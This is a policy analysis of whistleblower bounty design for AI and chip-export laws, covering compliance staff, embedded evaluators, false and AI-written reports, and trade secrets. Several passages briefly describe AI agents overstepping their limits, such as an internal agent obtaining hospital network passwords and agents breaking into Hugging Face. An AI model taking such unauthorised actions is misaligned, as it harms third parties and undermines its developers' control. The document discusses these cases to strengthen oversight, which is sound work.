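Compliance officers and internal auditors often have the best evidence because colleagues bring problems to them, but programs usually exclude them for the same reason. If a compliance officer could claim an award immediately, she might report a problem to the authority that the company was about to fix, and colleagues might stop confiding in her.

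The SEC lifts the exclusion in three situations. The compliance officer can claim if she reasonably believes that

- reporting is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors, or
- the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.

She can also claim once 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor, the audit committee or the chief legal or compliance officer. If they already knew, the 120 days run from when she received the information.

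These exceptions suit a slow accounting fraud better than an urgent danger. Suppose a compliance officer at an AI developer learns on a Monday that an AI agent running internally has obtained passwords to a hospital network. Engineers think the agent could damage the network within days, but managers want to keep it running until a test ends on Friday. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during such internal use, often long before a model's release.

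The compliance officer may report on Monday, but an SEC-style rule might not let her claim an award. To use the financial exception, she would have to argue that harm to the patients and the hospital would later lead to lawsuits that hurt the developer's investors. The obstruction exception would apply if managers were deleting logs, but probably not if they were only waiting. The third exception would make her wait 17 weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A compliance officer who learned of a similar attack in mid-July and told her supervisor that day would have had to wait until mid-November.

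The chips bill's financial exception is somewhat wider because it covers "significant financial harm" and does not specify whose. It might include the hospital's losses, but it might not cover a danger to life with no clear financial cost.

An AI law should let compliance staff claim immediately if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent death, serious injury or major damage to anyone's property. For less urgent violations, it could replace the 120 days with the company's deadline for reporting to the regulator. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's law, a compliance officer who saw a reportable incident on Monday could claim from Thursday if the company had not reported it. The company could still report first, and the officer would know how long to wait.

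Two drafting errors could undo this. The first is making an individual, rather than the company, legally responsible for reporting incidents. The SEC doesn't count a report as voluntary if the whistleblower had a legal duty to make it to the SEC. If an AI law made a named safety officer personally responsible for filing incident reports, a similar rule would disqualify the officer, who would know if one was missing. The second error is in the chips bill, whose exceptions also cover information obtained through crime. A thief could steal a company's files, tell its chief legal officer what they contained, wait 120 days and become eligible. *Issue Brief*, an analysis of the bill by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that this exception may be too broad.

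### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer and examine its models and safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

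It is unclear whether evaluators could claim under existing rules. The SEC excludes people whose firm a company has "retained" to perform compliance work or to investigate possible violations of law. An evaluator looking for deception by a model is not necessarily doing either. Payment doesn't settle the question, because funding arrangements differ. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the consulting firm Accenture's evaluation work directly but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

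Evaluators already earn a salary for finding problems, whoever pays them. Beri and Baker suggest that people with strong existing incentives to report, such as auditors, may need different terms from other whistleblowers. An award could also bias evaluators' work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, since a shareholder gains from a favorable finding. An evaluator who could win $5 million by proving a violation would have the opposite bias, and the company could cite that bias to dismiss her report.

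Awards could also lead companies to deny evaluators the access they now grant voluntarily. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. A company that feared a large fine because of an evaluator's claim would have another reason to show her less.

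However, salaries don't ensure that anyone outside the company hears about a problem. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves evaluators' staff and chooses which employees some of them may interview. An evaluator could therefore discover a violation that her contract bars her from publishing.

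The best rule would let evaluators report any suspected violation to the authority, whatever their contracts say, but would not pay them for findings that reach the authority through their normal work. They should become eligible for a bounty if the developer or their own managers suppress a finding, or if waiting would endanger lives. The bounty would then pay evaluators for taking a risk beyond their job. If a legislature later required companies to admit evaluators, there would be less reason to worry about companies shutting them out, and the rule could become more generous.

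Employees who speak to evaluators also need clear rules. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed their account. A bounty law could treat a report to an embedded evaluator like a report to the company's compliance office, so that the employee keeps her priority for an award.

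### Whether the company should hear first

Companies want employees to report internally before going to the government. A developer can switch off a dangerous agent in minutes, while an authority might need days just to understand the report. But an internal report warns managers, who may destroy evidence or work out who complained.

The car-safety program normally requires an internal report first. An employee who skips this step because she fears retaliation can't be sure the agency will later find her fear reasonable, which adds uncertainty when she is already risking her career.

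The SEC rewards internal reporting without requiring it. When the SEC (2010) proposed its rules, it acknowledged that awards might weaken companies' own compliance systems. Its final rule gives an employee who reports internally 120 days to bring the same information to the SEC, and it treats the date of her internal report as the date of submission. If she told the compliance office on March 1 and a colleague went to the SEC on April 1, she would still count as first if she filed with the SEC by June 29. She also gets credit for what the company discovers because of her report. If she reported one false statement and the company's investigation found three more that it passed to the SEC, all four could support her claim.

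According to IAPS, three quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels first. This shows that a program can preserve internal reporting without making it compulsory, though it doesn't prove that the incentives caused whistleblowers to report internally.

The chips bill neither requires nor rewards an internal report, and it penalizes people who warn the company first, because their information must still be new to Commerce when they submit it. The bill has no equivalent of the SEC's 120-day rule. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes how TechInsights, an independent research firm, found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which then told US authorities. Under the Senate text, a TechInsights analyst who applied for an award after that would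 probably get nothing, because Commerce already had the information.

An AI law should follow the SEC's approach. It also gives employees some reason to keep talking to their managers, who might otherwise hide problems from them, as happens in Nan and Zheng's model. But 120 days is too long while a danger continues. The law could protect an employee's place in line for 30 days in those cases, and for the full 120 when the violation is over.

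### Witnesses to chip smuggling

Most export violations happen outside the United States, according to IAPS. A US manufacturer may sell servers legally to a reseller in Singapore or Malaysia, which sends them on to China. The manufacturer sees only the first sale, while the reseller's warehouse staff see the new shipping labels. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

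The chips bill would let those warehouse workers claim a bounty regardless of their nationality. There is some reason to think they would, since an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in early 2025 over AI servers worth $390 million, and the SEC's program has received reports from more than 130 countries. The bill excludes individuals on US blacklists but doesn't exclude people just for working at a blacklisted company, so an employee of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Commerce put on its Entity List, could claim.

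Collecting the fine is the harder problem. Suppose a reseller diverts $100 million of servers. The maximum civil fine is $200 million, so the award could reach $60 million. If the reseller has only $2 million that the United States can seize, the award falls to $600,000, and even that may depend on help from a foreign government. Grunewald sees better prospects in cases against large server makers and distributors, which are often American or have assets in the United States. He also reports that the bureau is reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew of a violation. A foreign insider with messages between the reseller and its American supplier could provide that evidence.

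A Treasury program already pays for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and may cover some related export crimes. IAPS points out that the program pays only if Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a smuggling case that ended in a civil fine from Commerce alone would not qualify.

Some foreign witnesses may care more about a safe place to live than about money. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, which the United States grants to people who supply important information about crime or terrorism. A law enforcement agency has to request the visa, so an AI law should direct the authority that administers it to arrange requests for whistleblowers and their close family. Asylum is less dependable because applicants generally have to reach the United States first and must face persecution for reasons such as political opinion. A clerk whose former employer wants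 revenge may not qualify.

### Informants for AI treaties

If governments one day agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would worry that the others were cheating. Beri and Baker argue that an international whistleblower program could discourage secret violations by making them easier to discover. A hidden training project would need many engineers and technicians, any of whom might report it.

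The idea dates from the Cold War, when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed rewarding citizens who reported breaches of a disarmament treaty. The US-Soviet arms treaties relied instead on satellites and, later, inspections, so they offer no evidence of how effective paid informants would be.

A bounty program under an international AI treaty would need a different design from a domestic one. A government that breaks the treaty is unlikely to pay a fine from which an informant could take a share, so member states would have to pay fixed awards from a common fund. The informant's own government might treat the report as espionage. The treaty could require each country to legalize such reports and let informants emigrate with their families, but a country willing to break the main agreement might break those promises too. Rival governments could also plant false informants to force intrusive inspections.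 The treaty body should therefore use informants' reports to decide where to inspect, and pay only after inspectors confirm a breach.

### Reports that an AI system writes

An AI system can't claim an award under the chips bill because it is not an individual, but a person who uses one can often still claim. An employee who asks a chatbot to organize her notes still has independent knowledge, since the facts come from her work. So does an engineer who reads an alert from her company's automated monitoring system. The SEC's rule covers facts that people learn through their "experiences, communications and observations" in business, and it doesn't require them to have discovered the violation themselves.

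An outsider's right to claim is less clear when they tell an AI agent to search shipping records for signs of smuggling and forward the result. The SEC requires "your own analysis", though a person may do it with others, and defines analysis as "your examination and evaluation" of information. The claim would be reasonable if the person designed the search, checked the records and explained why they pointed to a violation, but weak if they forwarded the output unread. The SEC (2020) published guidance on the meaning of "independent analysis" two years before chatbots came into wide use. The authority could also argue that the analysis revealed only what was already available if anyone could get the same answer by asking the same public model.

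There are practical reasons to insist on human work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An authority that paid for unchecked AI output would have to do the checking itself, perhaps thousands of times.

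An AI bounty law should allow AI assistance but require the whistleblower to disclose it, identify the underlying records and declare under penalty of perjury that she has checked them. It should also refuse to pay for evidence that her AI agent obtained by breaking into a computer. The SEC excludes evidence because of how it was obtained only if a US court finds that the method broke criminal law, which may be hard to establish when no person intended the break-in.

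## Keeping fabricated reports from paying

Liars are only one source of bad reports, though opponents of whistleblower awards often warn that money will attract them. A rule aimed at liars can also punish an engineer who misread a graph. An AI bounty program has to deal with six problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer misreads a test score and reports a false filing | A quick check and no penalty |
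| Mass low-quality reports | Someone sends hundreds of chatbot-written accusations based on news stories | A limit on reports per person |
| Fabricated report | A dismissed employee invents an order to delete test logs | Corroboration, then prosecution |
| Manufactured violation | An engineer skips a required test, then reports that the company skipped it | No award for whoever caused the violation |
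| Disinformation | A rival invents a theft of model weights to delay a product | Corroboration and secrecy during the investigation |
| Forged evidence made with AI | A fake recording has a manager ordering staff to hide a result | Comparison with records the forger could not reach |

If someone causes a violation to collect a bounty, checking whether the report is true will not expose the fraud, because the violation really happened. The authority also has to ask who caused it. Honest errors deserve no penalty, since employees will misjudge rules that no court has interpreted, and some mistaken reports will still lead investigators to a real problem.

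### How false reports weaken deterrence

False reports can make companies less likely to obey the law. Givati (2018) explains why in the full article behind his advice on award size. A company that obeys the law may still have to pay a fine if someone lies about it convincingly. It will therefore comply only if its gain from a violation is less than

(p1 − p0) × F

where

- p1 is the chance that it pays a fine if it is guilty
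- p0 is the chance that it pays a fine if it is innocent
- F is the size of the fine

Suppose the fine is $30 million and guilty companies have a 20 percent chance of paying it. If innocent companies never pay, the law deters any violation worth less than $6 million to the company. If innocent companies have a 5 percent chance of paying, the law deters only those worth less than $4.5 million.

An authority could make this worse by accepting weaker evidence. If guilty companies then paid 30 percent of the time and innocent ones 20 percent, the authority would collect more fines but deter only violations worth less than $3 million.

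In Givati's model, a false report does harm only when it succeeds. In practice, one that fails also takes up investigators' time, which lowers the chance of catching guilty companies, and can hurt an innocent company if news of the investigation leaks.

The model also shows why awards need not attract many liars. A $3 million award is worth $900,000 to an honest employee whose report has a 30 percent chance of success, but only $30,000 to a liar whose report has a 1 percent chance. Raising the award by $1 million adds $300,000 to the honest employee's expected gain and $10,000 to the liar's. Givati therefore concludes that a higher risk of successful false reports generally calls for a larger award. But he says that if the risk is very high, the government may do better to hire investigators instead of offering awards.

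Givati assumes that liars and honest employees lose the same amount by reporting. That is reasonable for two people at the same company, but an outsider using a chatbot has no job there to lose and can write a report in a minute. An expected gain of $30 might be enough to get him to submit a false one.

### Penalties and court errors

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, by Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo, adds penalties for false accusations. In the simplest version of their model, the whistleblower receives an award if the court rules against the company and pays a penalty if the company wins. If the award equals the penalty and the court is right more than half the time, honest employees expect to gain by reporting and liars expect to lose. Where companies retaliate, this still holds if the award equals the penalty plus twice the cost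 of retaliation.

If retaliation costs an employee an expected $900,000, as in the earlier example of the AI researcher, a $3 million award would be paired with a $1.2 million penalty for a failed report. If true reports succeed 80 percent of the time and fabricated ones 5 percent, an honest employee expects to gain $1.26 million and a liar expects to lose $1.89 million.

But if only 10 percent of true reports succeed, the honest employee expects to lose $1.68 million. A new AI authority enforcing untested laws could easily succeed that rarely, so it should never penalize a whistleblower just because their case failed.

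In a more realistic version of the model, the whistleblower pays a penalty only if a second court finds that she lied. Even if that court wrongly convicted 5 percent of honest whistleblowers whose cases had failed, this employee's expected penalty would fall from $1.08 million to $54,000. Most of her remaining risk would come from retaliation.

Demanding stronger proof against companies stops more false reports from succeeding, but it also stops more true ones, and honest employees may decide not to report. Buccirossi and colleagues find that the only clearly helpful policy is to make courts more accurate, so that they convict fewer innocent companies and acquit fewer guilty ones.

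*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models the case where an authority can't verify a report at all. If the authority acts whenever someone reports, the company can infer from each intervention that somebody talked, which makes threats against potential whistleblowers more effective. The authority should therefore let reports influence its decisions without fully determining them.

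For example, suppose 10 of 100 chip resellers have been reported. The authority inspects 3 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Only a quarter of the inspected resellers had been reported, so the manager of an inspected reseller learns little about whether someone reported it. A rival who sends a fabricated report also can't be sure it will lead to an inspection.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's 2014 working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, suggests first getting people to complain and then increasing enforcement, while keeping each intervention equally uninformative about whether anyone complained. In the example, the authority could later inspect 6 of the 10 accused companies and 18 of the 90 others. This would be expensive, because most inspections would involve companies nobody had accused. With only a few frontier AI developers to watch, routine audits of all of them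 would be a simpler way to hide which ones had been reported.

### Screening a thousand reports

Even a good check lets through many false reports when true ones are rare. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them true. Its first check passes 90 percent of the true reports and 5 percent of the false ones. The reports that pass then go through a second check, which is equally accurate and independent of the first.

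| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one check | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| After two independent checks | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

Slightly more than half of the reports that pass the first check are false. The second check removes nearly all of these false reports, but the two checks together also reject 9 or 10 of the 50 true ones. The authority should therefore let whistleblowers resubmit rejected reports with more evidence.

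These results depend on the second check being independent. If one expert reads a forged test log and finds it convincing, a second expert who reads the same log will probably agree. In the worst case, the second check passes every false report that passed the first. The share of true reports among those that pass both then stays at about 49 percent, or falls slightly if the second check rejects some true ones.

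If the second check can't detect half of the false reports that passed the first, and stops 95 percent of the other half, about 62 percent of the reports that pass both checks will be true. A better second check would use a different source from the first, such as a cloud provider's records.

A flood of bad reports has a similar effect. If the authority received 10,000 reports and still only 50 were true, about 8 percent of those that passed one check would be true, and about 62 percent of those that passed two independent checks. Staff would also have ten times as many reports to read.

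### The SEC's tip counts

The SEC publishes how many tips it receives. The approximate figures below come from its annual report for fiscal 2025 and from *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the law firm Carlton Fields' summary of earlier reports.

| Fiscal year | Tips from two individuals | Tips from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

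In fiscal 2025, these two people together sent nearly 50 tips per working day. Carlton Fields questions the usefulness of their tips, but the SEC has not said that they made anything up. They could sincerely see fraud everywhere, or they could be submitting each suspicious transaction separately.

The SEC barred five people from its program in fiscal 2025, up from one the year before. These bans don't prove fabrication, because the SEC can bar someone for filing three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. Someone who never sent a false tip could be barred for repeatedly claiming credit for other people's cases.

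The SEC also denied awards to 275 individuals, but even an accurate tip can fail to meet its eligibility rules.

Awards have not caused an obvious crisis of false reports in the programs that researchers have studied. Dey and colleagues found that the quality of lawsuits did not fall when awards grew, and Fiorin found that payment did not make reports less accurate. But both findings come from a period when writing a plausible false report took some effort. The National Whistleblower Center goes too far in claiming there is no evidence that rewards lead people to make false reports, because the SEC's figures don't measure fabrication.

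### AI-written reports and the curl bounty

The curl project had a serious problem with AI-written reports. Curl is a free tool that many programs use to transfer data over the internet. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in curl through the platform HackerOne. Like other bug bounties, curl's paid only for flaws that the developers had confirmed.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced the end of the project's bug bounty payments in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting", and the program stopped on January 31, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

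Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, he added a form asking people whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

When the payments ended, curl also moved its security reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that this was a mistake and that the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without payments. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a later post by Stenberg, says the number of reports then doubled again but their quality improved. About 15 to 16 percent identified a real vulnerability, a return to the earlier rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance.

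Ending the payments may have driven away people who were guessing in the hope of a reward. But AI tools were also improving quickly, so the remaining reporters may have had better help. The number of reports did not fall, so ending the payments was not enough to make the work manageable.

The case also supports the earlier recommendation to allow AI assistance rather than ban AI-written reports. Before the payments ended, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. However, curl's experience suggests that many people won't disclose that they used AI.

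Government tip lines may be facing something similar. Excluding tips from the two prolific senders, the SEC received about 4,000 more tips in fiscal 2025 than the year before. AI-written tips could explain some of the increase, but so could more fraud or better publicity. The SEC's annual report doesn't explain the increase or mention AI.

An AI authority would probably find bad reports harder to handle than curl's maintainers did. A programmer can often test a reported flaw by running the code, but an investigator can't rerun a conversation in which a manager supposedly ordered someone to hide a test result.

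### Payment after proof

The most important protection is to pay only after the authority has proved a violation. This has few drawbacks for honest whistleblowers beyond the wait and the risk that the authority won't prove a true report. But as curl's experience shows, it doesn't stop people from sending bad reports when doing so takes almost no effort.

A company may pay $2 million to settle a fabricated accusation because fighting it would cost more, and a 30 percent award would then give the accuser $600,000. Before paying any award, the authority should record what independent evidence supports the main allegation, even if the company has agreed to a fine. The same rule should apply to awards that don't depend on a fine, such as those from an expert panel.

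Payment after proof also doesn't prevent blackmail. An innocent company with a 5 percent chance of wrongly paying a $30 million fine could save an expected $1.5 million by buying a liar's silence. Buccirossi and colleagues warn that employees might blackmail companies this way. They also oppose making internal reporting compulsory, partly because it could give guilty managers a chance to bribe honest employees.

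An AI law should deny awards to anyone who demands money in exchange for not reporting. It should still let a dismissed employee negotiate severance, because otherwise companies could treat every request for lost pay as blackmail.

### Sworn statements

The threat of a perjury charge, which the U.S. Senate's chips bill uses, works best against employees the authority can identify and prosecute. It would have little effect on an anonymous sender in another country.

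Criminal penalties are useful because most people can't pay a fine large enough to offset the temptation of a multimillion-dollar award. But the threat of prison can also frighten honest people. An engineer may be certain that a test failed but only suspect that her manager knew. The sworn form should let her separate what she saw, what others told her and what she inferred. She should then risk prosecution only if she lied about what she knew or how she knew it. The form should also state that an honest mistake is not perjury.

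The chips bill does not protect a whistleblower from retaliation if she reports information she knows is false. That is fair in principle, but a company could fire a whistleblower and then claim she was lying. The law should make the employer prove she knew the information was false.

### Bans and deposits

The chips bill allows people to be banned for making "multiple" reports that were not credible. This power is too loose, because the bill doesn't say how many reports that means or require any dishonesty. An engineer who reported two complicated problems that staff failed to understand could lose the right to report a third.

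An AI law should permanently ban people from receiving awards only if they knowingly lie or repeatedly ignore warnings about frivolous reports. Banned people should still be able to submit reports, because they may one day have proof of a serious danger. Staff could put their reports in a slower queue unless the reports include new records that investigators can check.

A refundable deposit would discourage mass reporting more directly. If each report required a $50 deposit, the SEC's two prolific senders would have had to put down about $600,000 in fiscal 2025. The authority would return each deposit unless it found the report frivolous.

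The deposit could be small if false reports rarely succeeded. If the award were $300,000 and the authority kept the deposit from every false report it caught, a $50 deposit would make fabrication unprofitable as long as fewer than one false report in 6,000 succeeded. If one in 100 succeeded, the deposit would have to be about $3,000, which many honest people could not afford to risk.

Even a $50 deposit could deter a warehouse worker in Malaysia, and a bank payment could reveal who had reported. A better rule would make the first three reports each year free and charge a deposit from the fourth. Few insiders would reach the limit. Someone could get around it by inventing new identities, as curl's reporters did, so anonymous whistleblowers who want more free reports should have to submit them through a lawyer who knows who they are.

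### Corroboration from logs and compute records

Stronger corroboration is the best way to distinguish true reports from false ones. Givati notes that people can fabricate testimony more easily than hard evidence. A personal secretary, for example, could invent a private conversation. But AI tools make hard evidence easier to forge, so investigators should check it against records the whistleblower doesn't control.

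Suppose an employee claims that her company secretly trained a model using 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state AI laws. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the training would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. Training on that scale would leave cloud bills, electricity records and chip-maintenance logs. A liar could invent a training log but would struggle to make all those records match it.

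A recording of a manager could also be forged, so it needs a similar check. Investigators should ask for the original file, find out whether the recorded meeting took place and look for messages sent afterwards. They shouldn't treat two experts' opinions of the same recording as independent evidence.

A law could also require developers to file a hash of each important test log with the authority on the day of the test. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If an employee later submitted an exact copy of the log, the authority could confirm that it matched the version the company hashed, without ever having held the log. A mismatch would not prove that the employee was lying, because the company might have altered the log before filing the hash.

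Corroboration also helps in court. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, US antitrust officials have opposed whistleblower rewards partly because they expected courts to demand more proof from paid witnesses. A case built on the company's own records depends less on whether a judge trusts the person who may receive the award.

The main danger for honest whistleblowers is exposure. If investigators ask for a single log that only six people have seen, managers will know where to look for the source. Investigators should ask for a wider set of records, even though that takes longer. They also shouldn't require whistleblowers to bring copies, since an employee who knows where a log is stored can help investigators without copying it. Some true reports will have no written record, so a lack of documents should lower a report's priority without automatically ending the case.

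### Rivals, short sellers and foreign states

Some people could profit from a false report without receiving an award. A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls. Suppose a fund has a $50 million short position in a chip supplier, and news of a smuggling investigation makes the shares drop 10 percent. The fund makes about $5 million, even if the authority later clears the company. A rival AI developer could also gain from an investigation that delayed a competitor's product.

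An AI law should require whistleblowers to disclose any short positions, work for competitors and payments from others for making the report, but it should not bar everyone with a financial interest. A hostile outsider can still be right. In January 2016 the SEC awarded more than $700,000 to an outsider, later identified as Eric Hunsader, for analysis that led to a $5 million fine against the New York Stock Exchange. Givati, who recounts the case, describes him as a critic of high-frequency trading, and his hostility may be why he looked so closely.

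Disclosure should also be simple. Most employees of AI developers own shares or stock options in their company, and some former employees will have joined a competitor. The form should ask about these interests in a few questions, and the authority should keep the answers confidential. It should deny an award to anyone who hides an important interest, but not to someone who forgets to list a retirement fund that holds a few shares of a chipmaker.

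Disclosure won't stop a foreign intelligence service, which would lie on the form and doesn't need an award. It might want to delay an American developer or trick the authority into collecting secrets that it could then steal. The authority should therefore confirm the main facts before making any public accusation or demanding sensitive files. It should keep the investigation secret where possible, which also limits what a short seller can gain. If a danger is serious and immediate, the authority may have to act before completing these checks. It should then take the least damaging step that would contain the danger, such as asking the developer to pause one AI agent instead of closing a whole data center.

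### People who cause the violation

If the award is smaller than the fine, a company can't profit by staging a violation, but an employee still can, at the company's expense. Givati recounts a related warning that a participant in a violation who expects a percentage of the penalty has a reason to expand the wrongdoing or draw colleagues into it. The IRS reduces awards for people who contributed to a tax violation or profited from it.

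To decide whether an AI whistleblower manufactured a violation, the authority should ask whether the violation would have happened without her and whether she intended it. An engineer who skipped a required test without telling anyone, then reported the company, should receive no bounty. An engineer who skipped it on her manager's orders would still qualify, like other subordinates.

Companies will often blame the whistleblower for the violation, especially if her name is on the command that released the model. The authority should have to prove that she intended to cause the violation before it can deny her an award for having caused it. If the company could defeat her claim just by showing that she had carried out the work, many of the best witnesses would be afraid to come forward.

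The law also has to discourage people from letting a violation continue. If a developer's fine grew by $1 million a month, an employee expecting 30 percent could add $1.8 million to her award by waiting six months. The authority could ignore, when calculating her award, any growth in the fine more than 30 days after she had enough evidence to report. This would be clearer than the SEC's reduction for delay. The authority should extend that period if she was trying to get the company to fix the problem or had good reason to fear for her safety.

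AI agents create another way to fabricate a violation. An engineer could instruct an agent to break into an outside computer system, then report the break-in as a loss of control. Before paying an award, investigators should examine the agent's instructions and find out who wrote them. Developers should have to keep those instructions and a record of any changes, because otherwise an honest employee might be unable to prove that the agent had acted on its own.

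## Protecting trade secrets and dangerous technology

Copying the company's files is often the easiest way for an employee to prove her claims, and a bounty can make copying them very profitable. Suppose the possible fine is $30 million and the award is 30 percent of it, or $9 million. If a folder of internal documents raises her chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, copying it adds $450,000 to her expected award. She may also copy far more than she needs, because she can't tell which files an investigator will find convincing.

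AI companies have good reason to object to a law that protects every disclosure about frontier models. Many of their most valuable assets are trade secrets, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. LawAI warns that under such a law, a company could acquire a rival's model weights and algorithms by hiring one employee who had access to them. Companies would then have less reason to pay for research.

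Reporting a violation can also endanger the public, because the proof may include material that can do harm just by spreading, such as model weights, working code for a cyberattack or instructions for making a weapon. An employee might send this material to an office that can't store it safely. Unlike a leaked supplier list, which would hurt only the company, leaked instructions for growing a pathogen might do the company little harm but endanger everyone else.

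*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies' fear of losing trade secrets may be overblown. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret even if the training method is, so an employee can often explain the problem without revealing anything a competitor could use. The paper also says that few whistleblowers have harmed a company by exposing its trade secrets, and that in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos. The authors campaign for whistleblower protection, and these past cases are weak evidence of what people would do for a $9 million award. But the first point is a good basis for a program, which could ask for the finding before asking for any files.

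### What the federal immunity covers

Before 2016, courts decided whether to excuse an employee who gave a trade secret to the government, weighing the kind of information, her purpose and how she got it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), a company could sue her over a confidentiality agreement even if the information never became public. *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposed a clear exemption, and Congress based the exemption in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 on an earlier draft of the article.

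The exemption in Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law if her disclosure meets three conditions.

She must make it in confidence. An email to an investigator can qualify, but a social media post can't.

An engineer must make the disclosure to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. She can therefore give a document to her lawyer, who passes it to the authority. The list leaves out foreign governments, so an OpenAI employee who sent Australia confidential files about the Medicare portal would not have been covered. It also leaves out embedded evaluators, unless they are officials or lawyers.

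To be protected, an employee must disclose a trade secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The word "suspected" protects an employee who turns out to be wrong. In a bounty program, a company could argue that an employee hoping for $9 million fails the "solely" requirement because she had a second purpose. The better reading is that she may be motivated by money as long as she uses the trade secret only for reporting. An AI bounty law should say so explicitly.

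A separate provision covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. The immunity extends to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention the immunity in any new agreement about confidential information. An employer that fails to do so can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it didn't notify.

The immunity has two large gaps. First, it covers disclosing a trade secret but does not clearly cover copying one. It gives no protection for unlawful access, and it doesn't stop a company from suing under other laws, such as contract or property law. Copying a trade secret without authorization is a federal crime if the person intends to convert it to the economic benefit of anyone but the owner and knows that this will injure the owner. A company could argue that a whistleblower's award is such a benefit. The argument looks weak, since the whistleblower is not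 selling the secret to anyone who would use it, but her lawyer couldn't promise that it would fail.

The second gap is that the conditions protect a secret's commercial value but don't account for how dangerous it is to the public. An engineer who suspected a violation could meet all three conditions by emailing model weights in confidence to a town official. An AI law therefore needs its own rules for dangerous material.

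### Immunity in court

In the first reported decision on the immunity, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the judge gave it little effect. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after company lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his own lawyer, and Unum sued. The judge refused to dismiss the trade secret claims because nobody had yet established what Loftus had taken or what he planned to do with it.

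In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Menell objected that a judge had treated the Act's immunity as an ordinary defense, which an employee must prove during a lawsuit, even though immunity is supposed to spare her the lawsuit. In his view, once an employee swears that she gave documents only to a lawyer or an official to report a violation, the company should need concrete evidence to the contrary before its suit can continue.

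In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), by contrast, a Pennsylvania federal court dismissed a company's trade secret claim against a former manager who had kept her work laptop. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2018), she had disclosed the documents to her lawyer under a court order in her discrimination suit. An engineer who has not yet sued anyone is closer to Loftus's position.

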